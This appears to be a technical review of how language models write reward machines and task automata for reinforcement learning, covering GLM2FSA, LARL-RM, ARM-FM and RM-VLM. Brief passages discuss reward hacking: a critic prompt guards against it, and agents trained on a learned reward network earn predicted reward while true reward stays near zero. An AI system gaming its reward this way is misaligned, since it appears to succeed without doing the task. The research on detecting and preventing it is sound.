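# Reward machines and task automata written by language models for reinforcement learning

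## What a reward machine is and what a language model is asked to write

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that computes the reward for an agent in reinforcement learning. Each state represents a stage of the task. Events in the environment, such as the agent picking up a key, move the machine from one state to another, and each move gives a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For some years afterwards, people either wrote the machines by hand or had an algorithm infer them from an agent's experience. Since 2022, researchers have also asked large language models to write them from a plain description of the task.

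Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and receives a numerical reward $r$. It looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Many algorithms do this by estimating a Q-function $q(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate of $q(s,a)$ after each step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. These methods make a Markov assumption, which is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

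Someone has to write the reward function, even for a robot in the real world, and the easiest one to write gives 1 when the task is completed and 0 otherwise. DoorKey, a puzzle in the MiniGrid suite of small grid worlds, uses this kind of reward. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the square. Researchers call such a reward sparse because an untrained agent, which moves more or less at random, seldom does all three things in order and so sees almost nothing but zeros.

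The other problem is that a reward may depend on history. In the office grid world that Toro Icarte and colleagues use as their running example, the task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office. Suppose the state is just the agent's position. Stepping into the office earns 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, but the cell, action and next cell are the same in both cases, so no function of $(s,a,s')$ can give both rewards. Such a reward is non-Markovian, and Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, write it as a function of the whole sequence of states and actions so far. They give the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door, where the agent is rewarded only at the end and only if it has done all three. An agent that optimises such a reward directly may also need a strategy that depends on the whole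 history, and there are far too many histories to learn about one by one.

### The definition

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, have a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) write the entire machine. They define a reward machine as a tuple of seven parts, $\langle U, u_I, \Sigma, \delta, R, F, \mathcal{L} \rangle$:

- $U$, a finite set of machine states;
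- $u_I$, the state in which the machine starts;
- $\Sigma$, the events that can cause a transition;
- $\delta$, the transition function, which takes the current machine state and an event and returns the next machine state;
- $R$, the reward function;
- $F$, the final states, which mark the task as complete;
- $\mathcal{L}$, the labeling function, a program or model that looks at what just happened in the environment and decides which event has occurred.

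At each training step, the agent acts, the labeling function returns an event, $\delta$ gives the new machine state, and $R$ gives the reward. The sequence of events from one episode (one attempt at the task, from reset to finish) is a trace. People often record the rewards with the trace.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the journal treatment of the same idea, differs on two points that affect how the machine is written. First, the machine's input at each step is the set of all events that currently hold, rather than a single symbol. The office world has eight events, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs, and $\delta$ must be defined for every one of them in every state. In practice, the person writing the machine labels each edge with a logical formula, such as "at the office and not on a decoration", which covers many inputs at once. Second, in the general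 definition each machine state outputs a whole reward function of $(s,a,s')$. A machine that outputs a number on each transition is a special case, called a simple reward machine. The general form is necessary when the reward also depends on something like how hard a robot pushes its joints. Every machine printed in the appendix of *ARM-FM* is a simple one.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches, including rewards that involve sequences, loops, either-or conditions and prohibitions. It can't count without limit. It can reward the third visit to a room by using a state to track each visit, but no finite machine can give a reward proportional to an unbounded number of visits.

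A task automaton is closely related to a reward machine. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), in which each state and input lead to exactly one next state and some states are accepting. The DFA accepts traces that complete the task and rejects the rest, whereas a reward machine outputs a reward at every step. To train an agent with a DFA, Abate and colleagues give a reward of 1 on entering an accepting state and 0 otherwise. This removes the dependence on history but leaves the reward as sparse as before. Assigning rewards to a DFA's transitions turns it into a reward machine, as Camacho and colleagues do with automata that they compile from logical formulas.

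### A machine for DoorKey

GPT-4o wrote the DoorKey machine in *ARM-FM* over a few rounds of criticism from a second model. This table adds short explanations of the states but otherwise shows the machine as printed in the paper.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no key yet) | `has_key` | u1 | +0.2 |
| u1 (holding the key) | `is_door_in_env_open` | u2 | +0.3 |
| u1 (holding the key) | `not_has_key` | u0 | −0.2 |
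| u2 (door opened) | `at_goal` | u3 | +1.0 |

Anything else leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. The printed format has no line for final states, but u3 acts as one because no transition leads out of it.

Now suppose a clumsy agent picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, opens the door and walks to the green square.

| What the agent does | Event | Machine moves | Reward | Running total |
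|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | `has_key` | u0 → u1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drops it | `not_has_key` | u1 → u0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Picks it up again | `has_key` | u0 → u1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opens the door | `is_door_in_env_open` | u1 → u2 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the green square | `at_goal` | u2 → u3 | +1.0 | 1.5 |

Without discounting, an agent that never drops the key also ends with 1.5, because the penalty exactly cancels the reward for the pick-up. Discounting makes the cancellation inexact, which is one reason to ask whether rewards like these are safe. The 1.5 counts only the machine's reward. Creus Castanver and colleagues train on the sum of that and the environment's own reward, which in DoorKey is the usual 1 at the goal.

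The labeling function here is four short Python functions, one per event. `has_key` checks whether the agent is holding a key, and `is_door_in_env_open` scans every cell of the grid for an open door. All four check a current condition rather than a change. `not_has_key` is true from the first step of the episode, but it has no effect in u0, which has no transition for it. In u1, the same condition means that the agent has lost the key. Once the door is open, the agent can drop the key without penalty because u2 doesn't require it. Reward machines often work this way, with simple events whose effect on the reward depends on the machine's state.

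### Why the pair of states makes the reward Markovian

The machine for the coffee task has a state $u_0$ for "no coffee yet" and a state $u_1$ for "has coffee". Stepping into the office gives a reward of 0 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$. If the agent's situation is the pair $\langle s,u \rangle$ of environment state and machine state, the two cases that looked identical are different situations, and each has one reward.

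For the pair to serve as a state in its own right, its future must also depend on nothing but the pair and the action. It does, because the machine is deterministic. The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ as it always did, and given that move there is only one place the machine can go:

$$p'(\langle s',u' \rangle \mid \langle s,u \rangle, a) = p(s' \mid s,a) \ \text{ if } u' = \delta(u, \mathcal{L}(s,a,s')), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

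The product of the environment and the reward machine is an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem with its history-dependent reward. The agent can therefore use any standard algorithm to learn a policy $\pi(a \mid s,u)$, where the machine state $u$ takes only a few values and replaces the full history.

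This is hardly necessary in DoorKey, because the full grid already shows what the agent is carrying and whether the door is locked, which is enough to work out the machine's state. With a full view of the grid, the machine's reward is therefore already Markovian, and the machine adds only the intermediate reward. For an agent that sees only part of the grid, the machine state also serves as a small memory, a use Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested in 2018.

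### Learning faster from a reward function with visible parts

Running a standard algorithm on the product has a cost. The agent now has as many copies of the environment as the machine has states, and a naive learner has to explore each copy separately. The 2018 remedy is Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps one Q-function per machine state and updates all of them after every step. The agent takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$. For each machine state $u$, whichever one the machine is really in, the algorithm works out the reward $r_u$ that the step would have earned there and the state $u'$ that would have come next, and moves the estimate $q_u(s,a)$ towards

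$$r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a').$$

This is possible only because the agent can inspect the machine. An agent with a black-box reward function learns what it earned, but not what it would have earned at another stage of the task. The 2018 running example has three office tasks (deliver coffee, patrol four locations, deliver coffee and mail) whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM maintains 13 Q-functions. If the agent happens to enter the office while on patrol, the step is useless for patrolling but still improves the Q-functions for both delivery tasks.

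Experience reuse proper, which the 2020 paper calls counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), applies the same idea to a single Q-function over pairs $\langle s,u \rangle$. After each step, the algorithm adds the real experience to the training data, along with a hypothetical one for each other machine state. With lookup tables, CRM and QRM perform identical updates, and both provably converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps visiting every state and action. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, which is awkward to build, while CRM only adds the machine state to the input of a single network. That network has to be bigger, though. In a task about touching coloured balls in the right order, CRM needed 3 layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's networks of 6 layers of 64 units.

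In 2018 QRM learned four office tasks to optimality within 50,000 steps, too few for plain Q-learning to find an optimal policy. Plain Q-learning also ran on the product of environment and machine, so knowledge of the machine state can't explain the gap. Sharing between tasks explains part of it: when Toro Icarte and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a single office task, CRM still did better, but by a smaller margin. In another experiment, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, had to shuttle between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. With CRM it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The same algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

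Hypothetical records help when the agent can stumble on one stage's goal during another stage, and the 2020 paper includes an experiment designed to show what happens when it can't. The robot must run through a chain of checkpoints in order and is rewarded only at the last. CRM helped in some runs but was unreliable. DoorKey has the same structure, since the agent can't reach the green square before opening the door. Most of the hypothetical records would describe situations that never arise, such as a machine in u2 while the door is still locked. Creus Castanver and colleagues use neither technique. Their algorithm stores only the transition that happened, and their policy receives the machine state as an embedding, a vector computed from a sentence that describes the current subtask. Their agents' speed therefore comes from the rewards on the transitions and from the policy's knowledge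 of which stage it is in.

Reuse also takes more computation. In tabular learning, the plain learner performs one update per step, while CRM performs one for every machine state, and with several tasks, one for every state of every task. Parallel hardware offsets some of the added running time.

### What somebody has to supply

All of these methods start from a finished machine. For a new task somebody has to provide:

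- the states;
- the transitions between them;
- the event vocabulary, meaning the set of events that the machine may use;
- the labeling function that detects those events;
- the reward on each transition.

DoorKey needs four of each (leaving out the "anything else" loops and the zero rewards), and a competent programmer could write it in an hour. The number of states grows quickly for more complicated tasks. A machine for delivering coffee and mail in either order needs five states, because it has to tell apart "coffee only" and "mail only". One of the coloured-ball tasks of 2020 asks the agent to touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the three pairs in any order. Each pair can be untouched, half done or done, so the machine needs $3^3 = 27$ states.

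Events are harder still, because the programmer must both choose them and make them detectable. Camacho and colleagues observe that the raw state may offer no usable building blocks, for example when it consists of pixels, and they leave the programmer to construct the vocabulary and the labeling function. The DoorKey functions are short only because the simulator lets them read what the agent is carrying. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, point out that a system working from camera images may have no such internal state to read. With algorithms that infer a machine from experience, people don't have to write the states and transitions, but they usually still have to define the events and make them detectable. The agent of Abate and colleagues has to observe the event labels as it explores, and Parac and Ardon find the same assumption in three other methods. Creus Castanver and colleagues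 argue that reward machines have remained confined to task-specific applications because experts design them by hand. Their own tests of generation quality covered 1,000 different tasks, more than anyone would want to encode manually.

Language models were first used to write the automaton, and later the labeling function as well. In 2022, GLM2FSA turned the steps that a language model wrote out for a task into a finite-state automaton. In LARL-RM (2024), a language model supplies a DFA that guides an algorithm for learning the reward machine while the agent trains. Creus Castanver and colleagues also describe L\*LM (2025), in which the language model answers a classical automaton-learning algorithm's questions about which traces belong to the task, with expert demonstrations as a further input. In their own ARM-FM, from the same year, the language model writes everything on the list, including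 the reward values and the Python code that detects events, plus a written instruction for each state, though a person still corrected the result in some environments. The event-detection code needs access to the simulator. RM-VLM (2026) removes this need by having a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judge from the images which events hold, while a language model writes the event vocabulary and the machine.

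## From a task description to states and transitions

A learning algorithm needs a finite list of states with transitions between them. A task description such as "cross the road" doesn't provide one, and neither does a language model's prose explanation of how to cross. GLM2FSA, LARL-RM, ARM-FM and RM-VLM differ in how they divide the work of producing this list between the language model and ordinary programs.

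### Rules that turn numbered steps into states

In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) prompt GPT-3 with "Steps for:" and a short name for the task, and the model fills in a numbered list. Their algorithm also biases the model towards a few keywords, presumably so that its sentences suit the next stage. When a step is too coarse, the algorithm prompts GPT-3 for its substeps in the same way, down to a depth the user chooses.

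The next stage uses no language model. A grammatical parser tags each word's part of speech, reduces words to their basic forms and joins each verb to its noun, so that "look both ways" becomes "look way". The program treats each of these verb phrases as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition. Every step becomes a state, and a final state with no way out follows the last one. The transitions depend on the wording:

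- A step without a keyword gets one unconditional transition to the next state, labelled with the step's action.
- A step that mentions another step's number gets a transition to that step's state.
- *If* creates a transition that needs the condition to hold. Otherwise the automaton stays where it is, or takes another branch if the step has a second *if* for the opposite case.
- *Wait*, *after* and *until* create a loop that holds the automaton in its state until the condition is true.

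For "cross the road at the traffic light", GPT-3 wrote four steps. Applying the rules to them gives five states:

| State | Step written by GPT-3 | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | Locate the traffic light | to q2 in any case, with the action "locate traffic light" |
| q2 | Wait for the traffic light to turn green | stays until "turn green" holds, then to q3 |
| q3 | Look both ways before crossing the road | to q4 in any case, with the action "look way" |
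| q4 | Cross the road if no cars are coming | stays while "car come" holds, otherwise to q5 with the action "cross road" |
| q5 | (end) | stays |

Yang and colleagues call this a controller. It assigns actions to states, whereas a reward machine leaves the actions to the agent and rewards it for progress. Only q2 and q4 have conditions that could serve as events. Rewarding an agent for getting across would require adding an event such as "on the other side", because the automaton contains only the action of crossing. In their case studies, they build and check controllers but don't train an agent with them.

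The rules reproduce whatever the model wrote, including its mistakes. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the substeps of crossing a road without a traffic light. After "walk across the road", it added that the pedestrian should look both ways again on the other side, finish if no cars are coming, and otherwise go back to step 1. The resulting automaton lets an agent that has already crossed go back to the start, from which it may cross again. Yang and colleagues point out this flaw and use it to argue for formally checking the result.

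Under the published rules, the program would also misclassify a condition that the model introduces with *unless* as an action, because *unless* is not one of the keywords. The model's own phrases become the automaton's vocabulary, so "cross the road" and "walk across the road" would count as different things. Before checking an automaton, the algorithm therefore uses GPT-3 to compare each pair of phrases and merges those that GPT-3 classifies as equivalent.

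Yang and colleagues also tried specialised subjects. Asked for the steps of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, GPT-3 listed six, from defining the problem, through sharing the inputs secretly, to verifying and decrypting the output. None of the steps contains a keyword, so the rules produce a straight chain, with no branch for a failed verification. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method extracts expert knowledge. It is evidence that the method extracts an order of steps, but much of what an expert would add is what to do when a step goes wrong.

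### Mapping an expert's answer onto given events

GLM2FSA uses a fixed set of keywords that carries over from task to task, and it takes its verb phrases from the language model's text. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, criticise it for mapping verb phrases onto a predefined set of verbs that an expert would have to draw up for each domain, which isn't quite accurate. The basic form of their own method, LARL-RM, does use a fixed list of events and actions.

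Their test task is a car on a small map of American roads with five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. The car must drive to an intersection J and turn right there, but only when the light is green (g), no car is coming from the left (c) and no pedestrian is on the right (p). It then continues to a second intersection, b, and drives straight on under similar conditions. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces the automaton over three prompts:

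1. The first prompt gives the model the persona of an expert in American road traffic rules, asks what to do when turning right at an intersection and adds "Let's think step by step". The answer begins with getting into the right-hand lane, signalling, and checking for traffic and pedestrians.
2. The next prompt lists the available events and actions and asks the model to map each step onto them. The map has no lanes and the car has no indicator, so the first two pieces of advice have nothing to map onto.
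3. The last prompt supplies the task description and the mapped steps and asks for the states and transitions.

A program assembles the replies into a DFA. It adds one state and one transition per instruction and marks the last state as accepting, so, like GLM2FSA's default rule, it tends to produce chains.

For the right turn, the DFA has a single condition, $J \land g \land \lnot c \land \lnot p$, meaning that the car is at J, the light is green, and no car or pedestrian is in the way. This leaves out the drive to b, but it is enough for LARL-RM, which uses the DFA to help a separate algorithm find the reward machine. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues call a DFA compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every sequence of events that ends in a positive reward. It may also accept sequences that earn nothing, so a DFA that accepted everything would always be compatible, though useless.

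The damaging error is therefore a DFA that requires too much. In a variant of the task, the car can take any route to its destination, but the model's DFA still required it to pass through J first, so the DFA was incompatible with the task. The expert persona may encourage this mistake, since a step-by-step answer describes one good way of doing the task and the DFA then requires it. LARL-RM detects such conflicts during training and prompts the model again.

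A variant called MixedR doesn't require anyone to list the events and actions. The prompt shows the model several example DFAs, each with a short description, then states the new task and asks for its DFA with step-by-step reasoning. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues suggest MixedR for more complicated automata and think the examples needn't relate to the task, but they report no comparison between the two kinds of prompt. If the model invents its own events, somebody still has to connect them to what the environment can detect, a step that the fixed list makes unnecessary.

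### Writing the machine directly, with a critic

Creus Castanyer and colleagues skip the prose. Their first prompt already asks for a machine in a fixed plain-text format, with lines for the states, the initial state, the transitions and the rewards. The DoorKey version describes the objects in the grid, states the mission in one sentence and lists the agent's actions for reference. The machine has to meet these demands:

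- Its rewards should be dense, meaning that they guide the agent along the way and don't all wait at the goal.
- Its events must be true-or-false functions of the environment's state. Raw actions such as "pick up" are not allowed.
- It should have as few states and transitions as possible, with everything irrelevant in one "else" loop per state.
- Event names must be valid names for Python functions, because a later prompt asks for one function per event.

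A critic, a foundation model with a different prompt, then reviews the draft. It checks the points above and several that the generator's prompt leaves out. Every possible change in the important events must either have its own transition or fall under "else", and the critic should look for missing edge cases. Rewards should be positive for progress and negative or zero for a step backwards, and they must not permit reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task. The order of the states must enforce the logic of the mission, with no unreachable states or accidental loops. The critic either reports that no changes are necessary or lists required changes, which the generator uses to revise its draft. This process took three rounds for DoorKey.

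The resulting DoorKey machine has an "else" loop in every state and a penalty for losing the key. But some of the demands conflict. A machine that ignores a dropped key is more compact than one that tracks it, and it still technically satisfies the coverage rule, because "else" matches any event without its own transition. In UnlockPickup, a related puzzle, the initial machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up, and a person had to ask for one.

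The person does this by taking the critic's place. Creus Castanyer and colleagues built an interface that lets a human operator step in at any round. The generator then receives the human's comment, written in ordinary language, along with all earlier drafts and criticisms. In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches side rooms for a key, the model's machine gave too little reward along the way. The human asked for intermediate rewards and suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as possible signs of progress, and the model worked out the details. For the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, a person changed the reward values but not the events. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven environments or groups of environments, and people intervened in three. DoorKey is not among the three, but it also had a human check at the end.

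Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D world, required no intervention. The agent has to mine a diamond, and the model supplied the order of wood, stone, iron and diamond without guidance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider this notable, and it does show what a model can contribute when a task resembles something widely written about. However, the machine printed in their appendix is faulty. It declares states u0 to u3, but its last transition leads to u4. The transitions form a chain, but all four rewards are assigned to moves from u0 to u1, and only the one for wood matches an existing transition. Read literally, the machine would reward only wood. The trained agent did learn the whole sequence, so the training code must have differed from the printed version or read it loosely. The critic's instructions cover format and logic, and a simple program could catch this kind of fault.

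### An instruction for every state

Besides the states and transitions, the model in ARM-FM writes a short instruction $l_u$ for each machine state $u$, such as "pick up a blue key". Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the result a language-aligned reward machine. An embedding function $\phi$, taken from a language model, converts each instruction into a vector $z_u = \phi(l_u)$. At each step, the policy network $\pi(s_t, z_{u_t})$ receives the agent's observation $s_t$ and the vector for the machine's current state $u_t$. When an event moves the machine to a new state, the vector changes and the agent starts on the next subtask using the same network.

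A state number would distinguish the stages of one machine just as well as an embedding, but it wouldn't help across machines, because state 1 might mean "find a key" in one and "push the ball aside" in another. Texts with similar meanings have embedding vectors that lie close together, so what the network has learned about picking up a blue key helps it learn to pick up a red one. LARL-RM instead keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state, so its agent learns each stage separately.

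To test the parts, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on 1, 3, 5 and 10 tasks at once from XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of grid-world puzzles.

| What the agent gets | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither machine rewards nor instructions | Fails as the number of tasks grows |
| Instructions only | Weak, and gets worse quickly with more tasks |
| Machine rewards only | Learns several tasks, but struggles without knowing the current subtask |
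| Both | Still performs well on 10 tasks |

The comparison doesn't include an agent that receives the rewards and a plain number for each machine state, so the gain from the instructions might come from any signal of the current stage and not specifically from language. In a separate demonstration that bears more directly on language, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it the machine for a third, which combined subtasks from training. The agent solved the third task with no further training. The researchers expect this to work only if each instruction in the new machine is close to one from training, so the agent is recombining familiar skills within one domain.

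They also plotted the embeddings of thousands of instructions from 1,000 generated tasks. Instructions for the start, middle and end of a task formed separate clusters, and similar instructions from different tasks were close together. This confirms that the model words its instructions consistently, which is necessary for transfer. The training experiments test whether a policy can use this similarity.

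### Small machines multiplied together

Parac, Ardon and colleagues first prompt a language model, Gemma-4-31B, for a single event vocabulary that covers all the tasks in an environment. They then give it one task at a time, with a description of the scene and its physical constraints, and ask for a separate machine for each independent sub-task. A program combines these into one machine by taking their cross-product. Each state of the combined machine records one state from every small machine, and each event advances the small machines that respond to it.

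Suppose a robot has to open both a drawer and a window, each of which may be locked. The drawer and the window each need a machine with three states (locked, unlocked, open). The product of the two machines has $3 \times 3 = 9$ states, which cover every order in which the robot can work through the two locks and the two handles. The language model only has to write the two three-state machines. The coloured-ball task with 27 states has the same structure, with three pairs that the agent may touch in any order, so three machines of three states would be enough.

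Parac and colleagues tested this against a prompt that asks for the full machine at once. They used 12 tasks in three environments, ran each ten times, gave the model the correct events and compared its machines with expert-written ones. With sub-task machines, the result was equivalent to the expert's in every run. The single prompt did equally well on all four grid-world tasks but failed in all ten runs on three of the four robot tasks, including "Open both the drawer and the window". Parac and colleagues link the failures to tasks that allow several valid orders. That can't be the whole explanation, because one grid-world task also allows several orders: the agent visits six objects, red before blue before green, and may take the two objects of each colour in either order. The locks probably matter too, since the model must fit them into every order.

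The method depends on finding independent sub-tasks. A strict sequence such as "red box, then green box, then blue box" has none, though the single prompt handled that task without error. The sub-task machines can also be malformed. When the model used its own events instead of the correct ones, some runs produced machines with two possible next states for the same input, which violates the definition of a reward machine.

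These results concern the text of the machines. Parac and colleagues trained agents with the experts' events and machines, so their training results show how well an agent learns from a correct machine when a vision-language model detects the events. Any evidence that agents could learn from the generated machines comes from the generation tests.

### What a human still supplies

| Method | How the structure arises | What a person supplies |
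|---|---|---|
| GLM2FSA | A program applies rules to numbered steps | A few words naming the task; the keyword rules, once for all tasks |
| LARL-RM | The model maps its own steps and then states the transitions | The persona and question; a list of events and actions, or example DFAs |
| ARM-FM | The model drafts the machine and revises it after criticism | A description of the environment and the mission; in some environments, corrections |
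| RM-VLM | The model writes sub-task machines and a program combines them | The task descriptions; a description of the scene and its physical constraints |

GLM2FSA takes the shortest input but also produces the least, since its output is neither a reward machine nor tied to a particular environment. The other three have to fit the events of an actual simulator or robot, so somebody has to describe that environment to the model. LARL-RM's basic form requires a formal list, while ARM-FM and RM-VLM accept ordinary prose, which is easier to write but can contain much of the solution. For example, if the constraints given to RM-VLM mention that a locked drawer won't open, the model doesn't have to work out the intermediate stage. In Craftium, the model already had the equivalent knowledge. For an invented game with unfamiliar rules, a person would have to write it down.

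People also supply judgement, which is harder to tabulate. They noticed, for example, that the UnlockPickup machine overlooked the dropped key and that the KeyCorridor machine was too sparse. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say their method benefits from human verifiers but doesn't strictly need them. They could cite the 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid machines produced without human intervention, but only another language model checked those machines.

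Other systems use the language model differently. In L\*LM, the model writes no states and only answers a learning algorithm's questions. Parac and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Yang, Neary and Topcu in which a language model constructs an automaton and an image detector evaluates its events. The automaton controls the robot directly, as in GLM2FSA, and no policy is learned.

None of the four methods writes machines for a team of agents. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite research from 2021 and 2023 on dividing a team's finished reward machine among its members. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues name the multi-agent case as future work. A generator for teams would also have to account for which agent can observe which event, and none of the prompts above covers this.

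## Choosing events and detecting them in the environment

A reward machine's only input from the environment is a sequence of events. If two episodes produce the same sequence, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same rewards in both, whatever else the agent did differently. It therefore can't reward or forbid anything that its event vocabulary leaves out. Adding states doesn't help, because a state only records which events have already happened.

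GeoGrid, a grid world of 64 cells from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), is a small example. It contains six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Its vocabulary has five events, which are true when the agent stands on a red object, a green object, a blue object, a circle or a triangle. A red triangle needs no event of its own, because a transition can require "red and triangle". One of the tasks is to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. Nobody could write a machine for this task without the two shape events, because the red triangle and the red circle would produce the same label. The five events have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, but only seven ever occur (one for an empty cell and one for each object). A transition can depend on any subset of those seven, which gives $2^7 = 128$ different conditions.

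The events a machine needs also depend on its format. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prescribe a format in which each transition has a single event name, with no "and" or "not". The DoorKey machine therefore needs `not_has_key` as a separate event from `has_key`, and the KeyCorridor machine has an event called `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key`. Such a format also needs a rule for steps on which two events hold at once. In the robot-arm machine, for example, `near_object` and `grasp_success` lead from the first state to different states, but a gripper that has grasped an object is presumably also near it. Parac and Ardon allow logical formulas on transitions, so they can instruct the model never to propose two events that are negations of each other.

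### Who chooses the events

An expert can fix the list of events in advance, as in LARL-RM's basic form with its traffic lights and intersections. Li and colleagues also fix the list in advance. Their second environment, DrawerWorld, is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Its list has eleven events, covering whether each drawer is open, whether the arm has lifted each box, and whether each box is in each drawer.

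Given such a list of events, a language model only has to translate the task description into a reward machine. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 a one-line description of each GeoGrid event and a description of the reward in English, and ran each model five times on each of four tasks. o3 wrote a correct machine every time. GPT-4o did so on three tasks, but got one transition wrong in every attempt at the fourth. The researchers' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions. The drawback of a fixed list is that it limits which tasks can be specified. For example, a user can't tell the DrawerWorld agent to stack the red box on the blue one, because no event records that.

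GLM2FSA doesn't need such a list because it takes its phrases from the steps the language model writes. But a phrase such as "turn green" isn't connected to any sensor. The vocabulary can be unrestricted only because no system has to detect these events yet.

In ARM-FM, the model invents the events for each task while it writes the machine. The vocabulary fits the task, but the same fact gets different names in different tasks. Holding a key is `has_key` in DoorKey, `got_key` in KeyCorridor and `got_y_key` in UnlockToUnlock, where the key is yellow. Sometimes the meaning differs too. DoorKey's machine requires an open door, while BlockedUnlockPickup's requires `door_unlocked`, which is already true when the door is shut but no longer locked. This duplication adds little work if detecting another event takes a few lines of code, but it would add much more if each event needed its own labelled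 data.

In the prompt that lists all of an environment's tasks, Parac and Ardon instruct the model to include only conditions that the tasks mention directly, leave out preconditions, avoid counting events, and distinguish exactly the objects that the tasks distinguish.

In their robot environment, the joint prompt adds events that one task alone would not call for. "Open both the drawer and the window" doesn't mention locks, so under these rules that task gives no reason to include an "unlocked" event. Another task, Close+Lock, tells the robot to close both and then re-engage the locks. The shared vocabulary therefore includes lock events, which the machine for opening can use as intermediate stages.

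Over ten runs, the generated vocabularies could always express everything that the expert's events expressed and the tasks required. The same language model checked this by rewriting each generated event as a formula over the expert's events, so the check was not fully independent. For GeoGrid, the model proposed six events, one per object, whereas the expert used one event for each of three colours and two shapes. Both vocabularies can describe every task, but the machines were slightly worse with the generated events. Of 120 machines, 114 matched the expert's, compared with all 120 when the model used the expert's vocabulary.

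### Code that reads the simulator

ARM-FM's labeling function for holding a key has one line, which returns `env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"`. Here `env` is the simulator, and `env.carrying` is the object the agent is holding, or `None` if it is holding nothing. The first half of the line checks that the agent is holding something, because reading the type of `None` would crash the program. The second half checks that the object is a key. If both halves are true, the event is true and the reward machine can change state.

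If its code is correct, this detector never makes a mistake, and it takes almost no time to run. It works because MiniGrid's programmers stored what the agent is holding in a variable, `carrying`, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues told the language model about it. Their prompt for the labeling code lists what the functions may use: a lookup for the object in any cell, the agent's position and direction, `carrying`, the size of the grid, and a few attributes of doors, keys and goals. They have to write a new list for each kind of environment.

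The code can also read more than the agent observes. `is_door_in_env_open` scans the whole grid, including cells that an agent with a limited view can't see, so the machine could give the agent information about a door behind a wall. This is harmless in DoorKey because the agent has to open the door itself.

In robot control, unlike in grid worlds, someone has to set a distance threshold for an event such as `near_object`, because distance is continuous and the event is either true or false.

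The labeling functions need this access after training too. The policy takes the machine's state as an input, and that state depends on the labels, so the functions must run whenever the agent acts. A robot in a kitchen has no `carrying` variable, so someone would have to build one from its sensors, which is the original detection problem. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that ARM-FM accepts any true-or-false test as a labeling function, including a question to another model, though they used only code.

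### A classifier trained on labelled trajectories

Li and colleagues learn the labeling function from data. They train a neural network on recorded trajectories in which every step is marked with the events that hold, so that it predicts from a state whether each event is true. They then freeze the network and use it with any new reward machine defined over the same events. After each action, the network labels the new state, the machine updates its state and outputs a reward, and the agent learns from that reward without ever receiving the true labels or the true reward.

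The GeoGrid data consists of 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps from an agent that moved at random. The DrawerWorld data consists of 350 trajectories in which the robot was steered by hand to open drawers and lift boxes, but never deliberately handled more than one box per trajectory. The DrawerWorld agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in order, a task that no recorded trajectory completes. This works because the classifier only has to recognise conditions such as "the red box is up", and the machine tracks their order.

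A comparison with a less modular approach supports the same point. The researchers trained one network on the same labels to predict the reward for each whole task from the history, and gave it the test tasks in advance. Agents trained on its rewards earned nothing on any of the seven tasks. In DrawerWorld, the network gave them high rewards, but their reward under the true labels was near zero. An agent could exploit a classifier for single events in the same way, by seeking out states that the classifier wrongly labels as progress. In these experiments, though, when agents trained with event classifiers increased their own reward, the true reward also increased.

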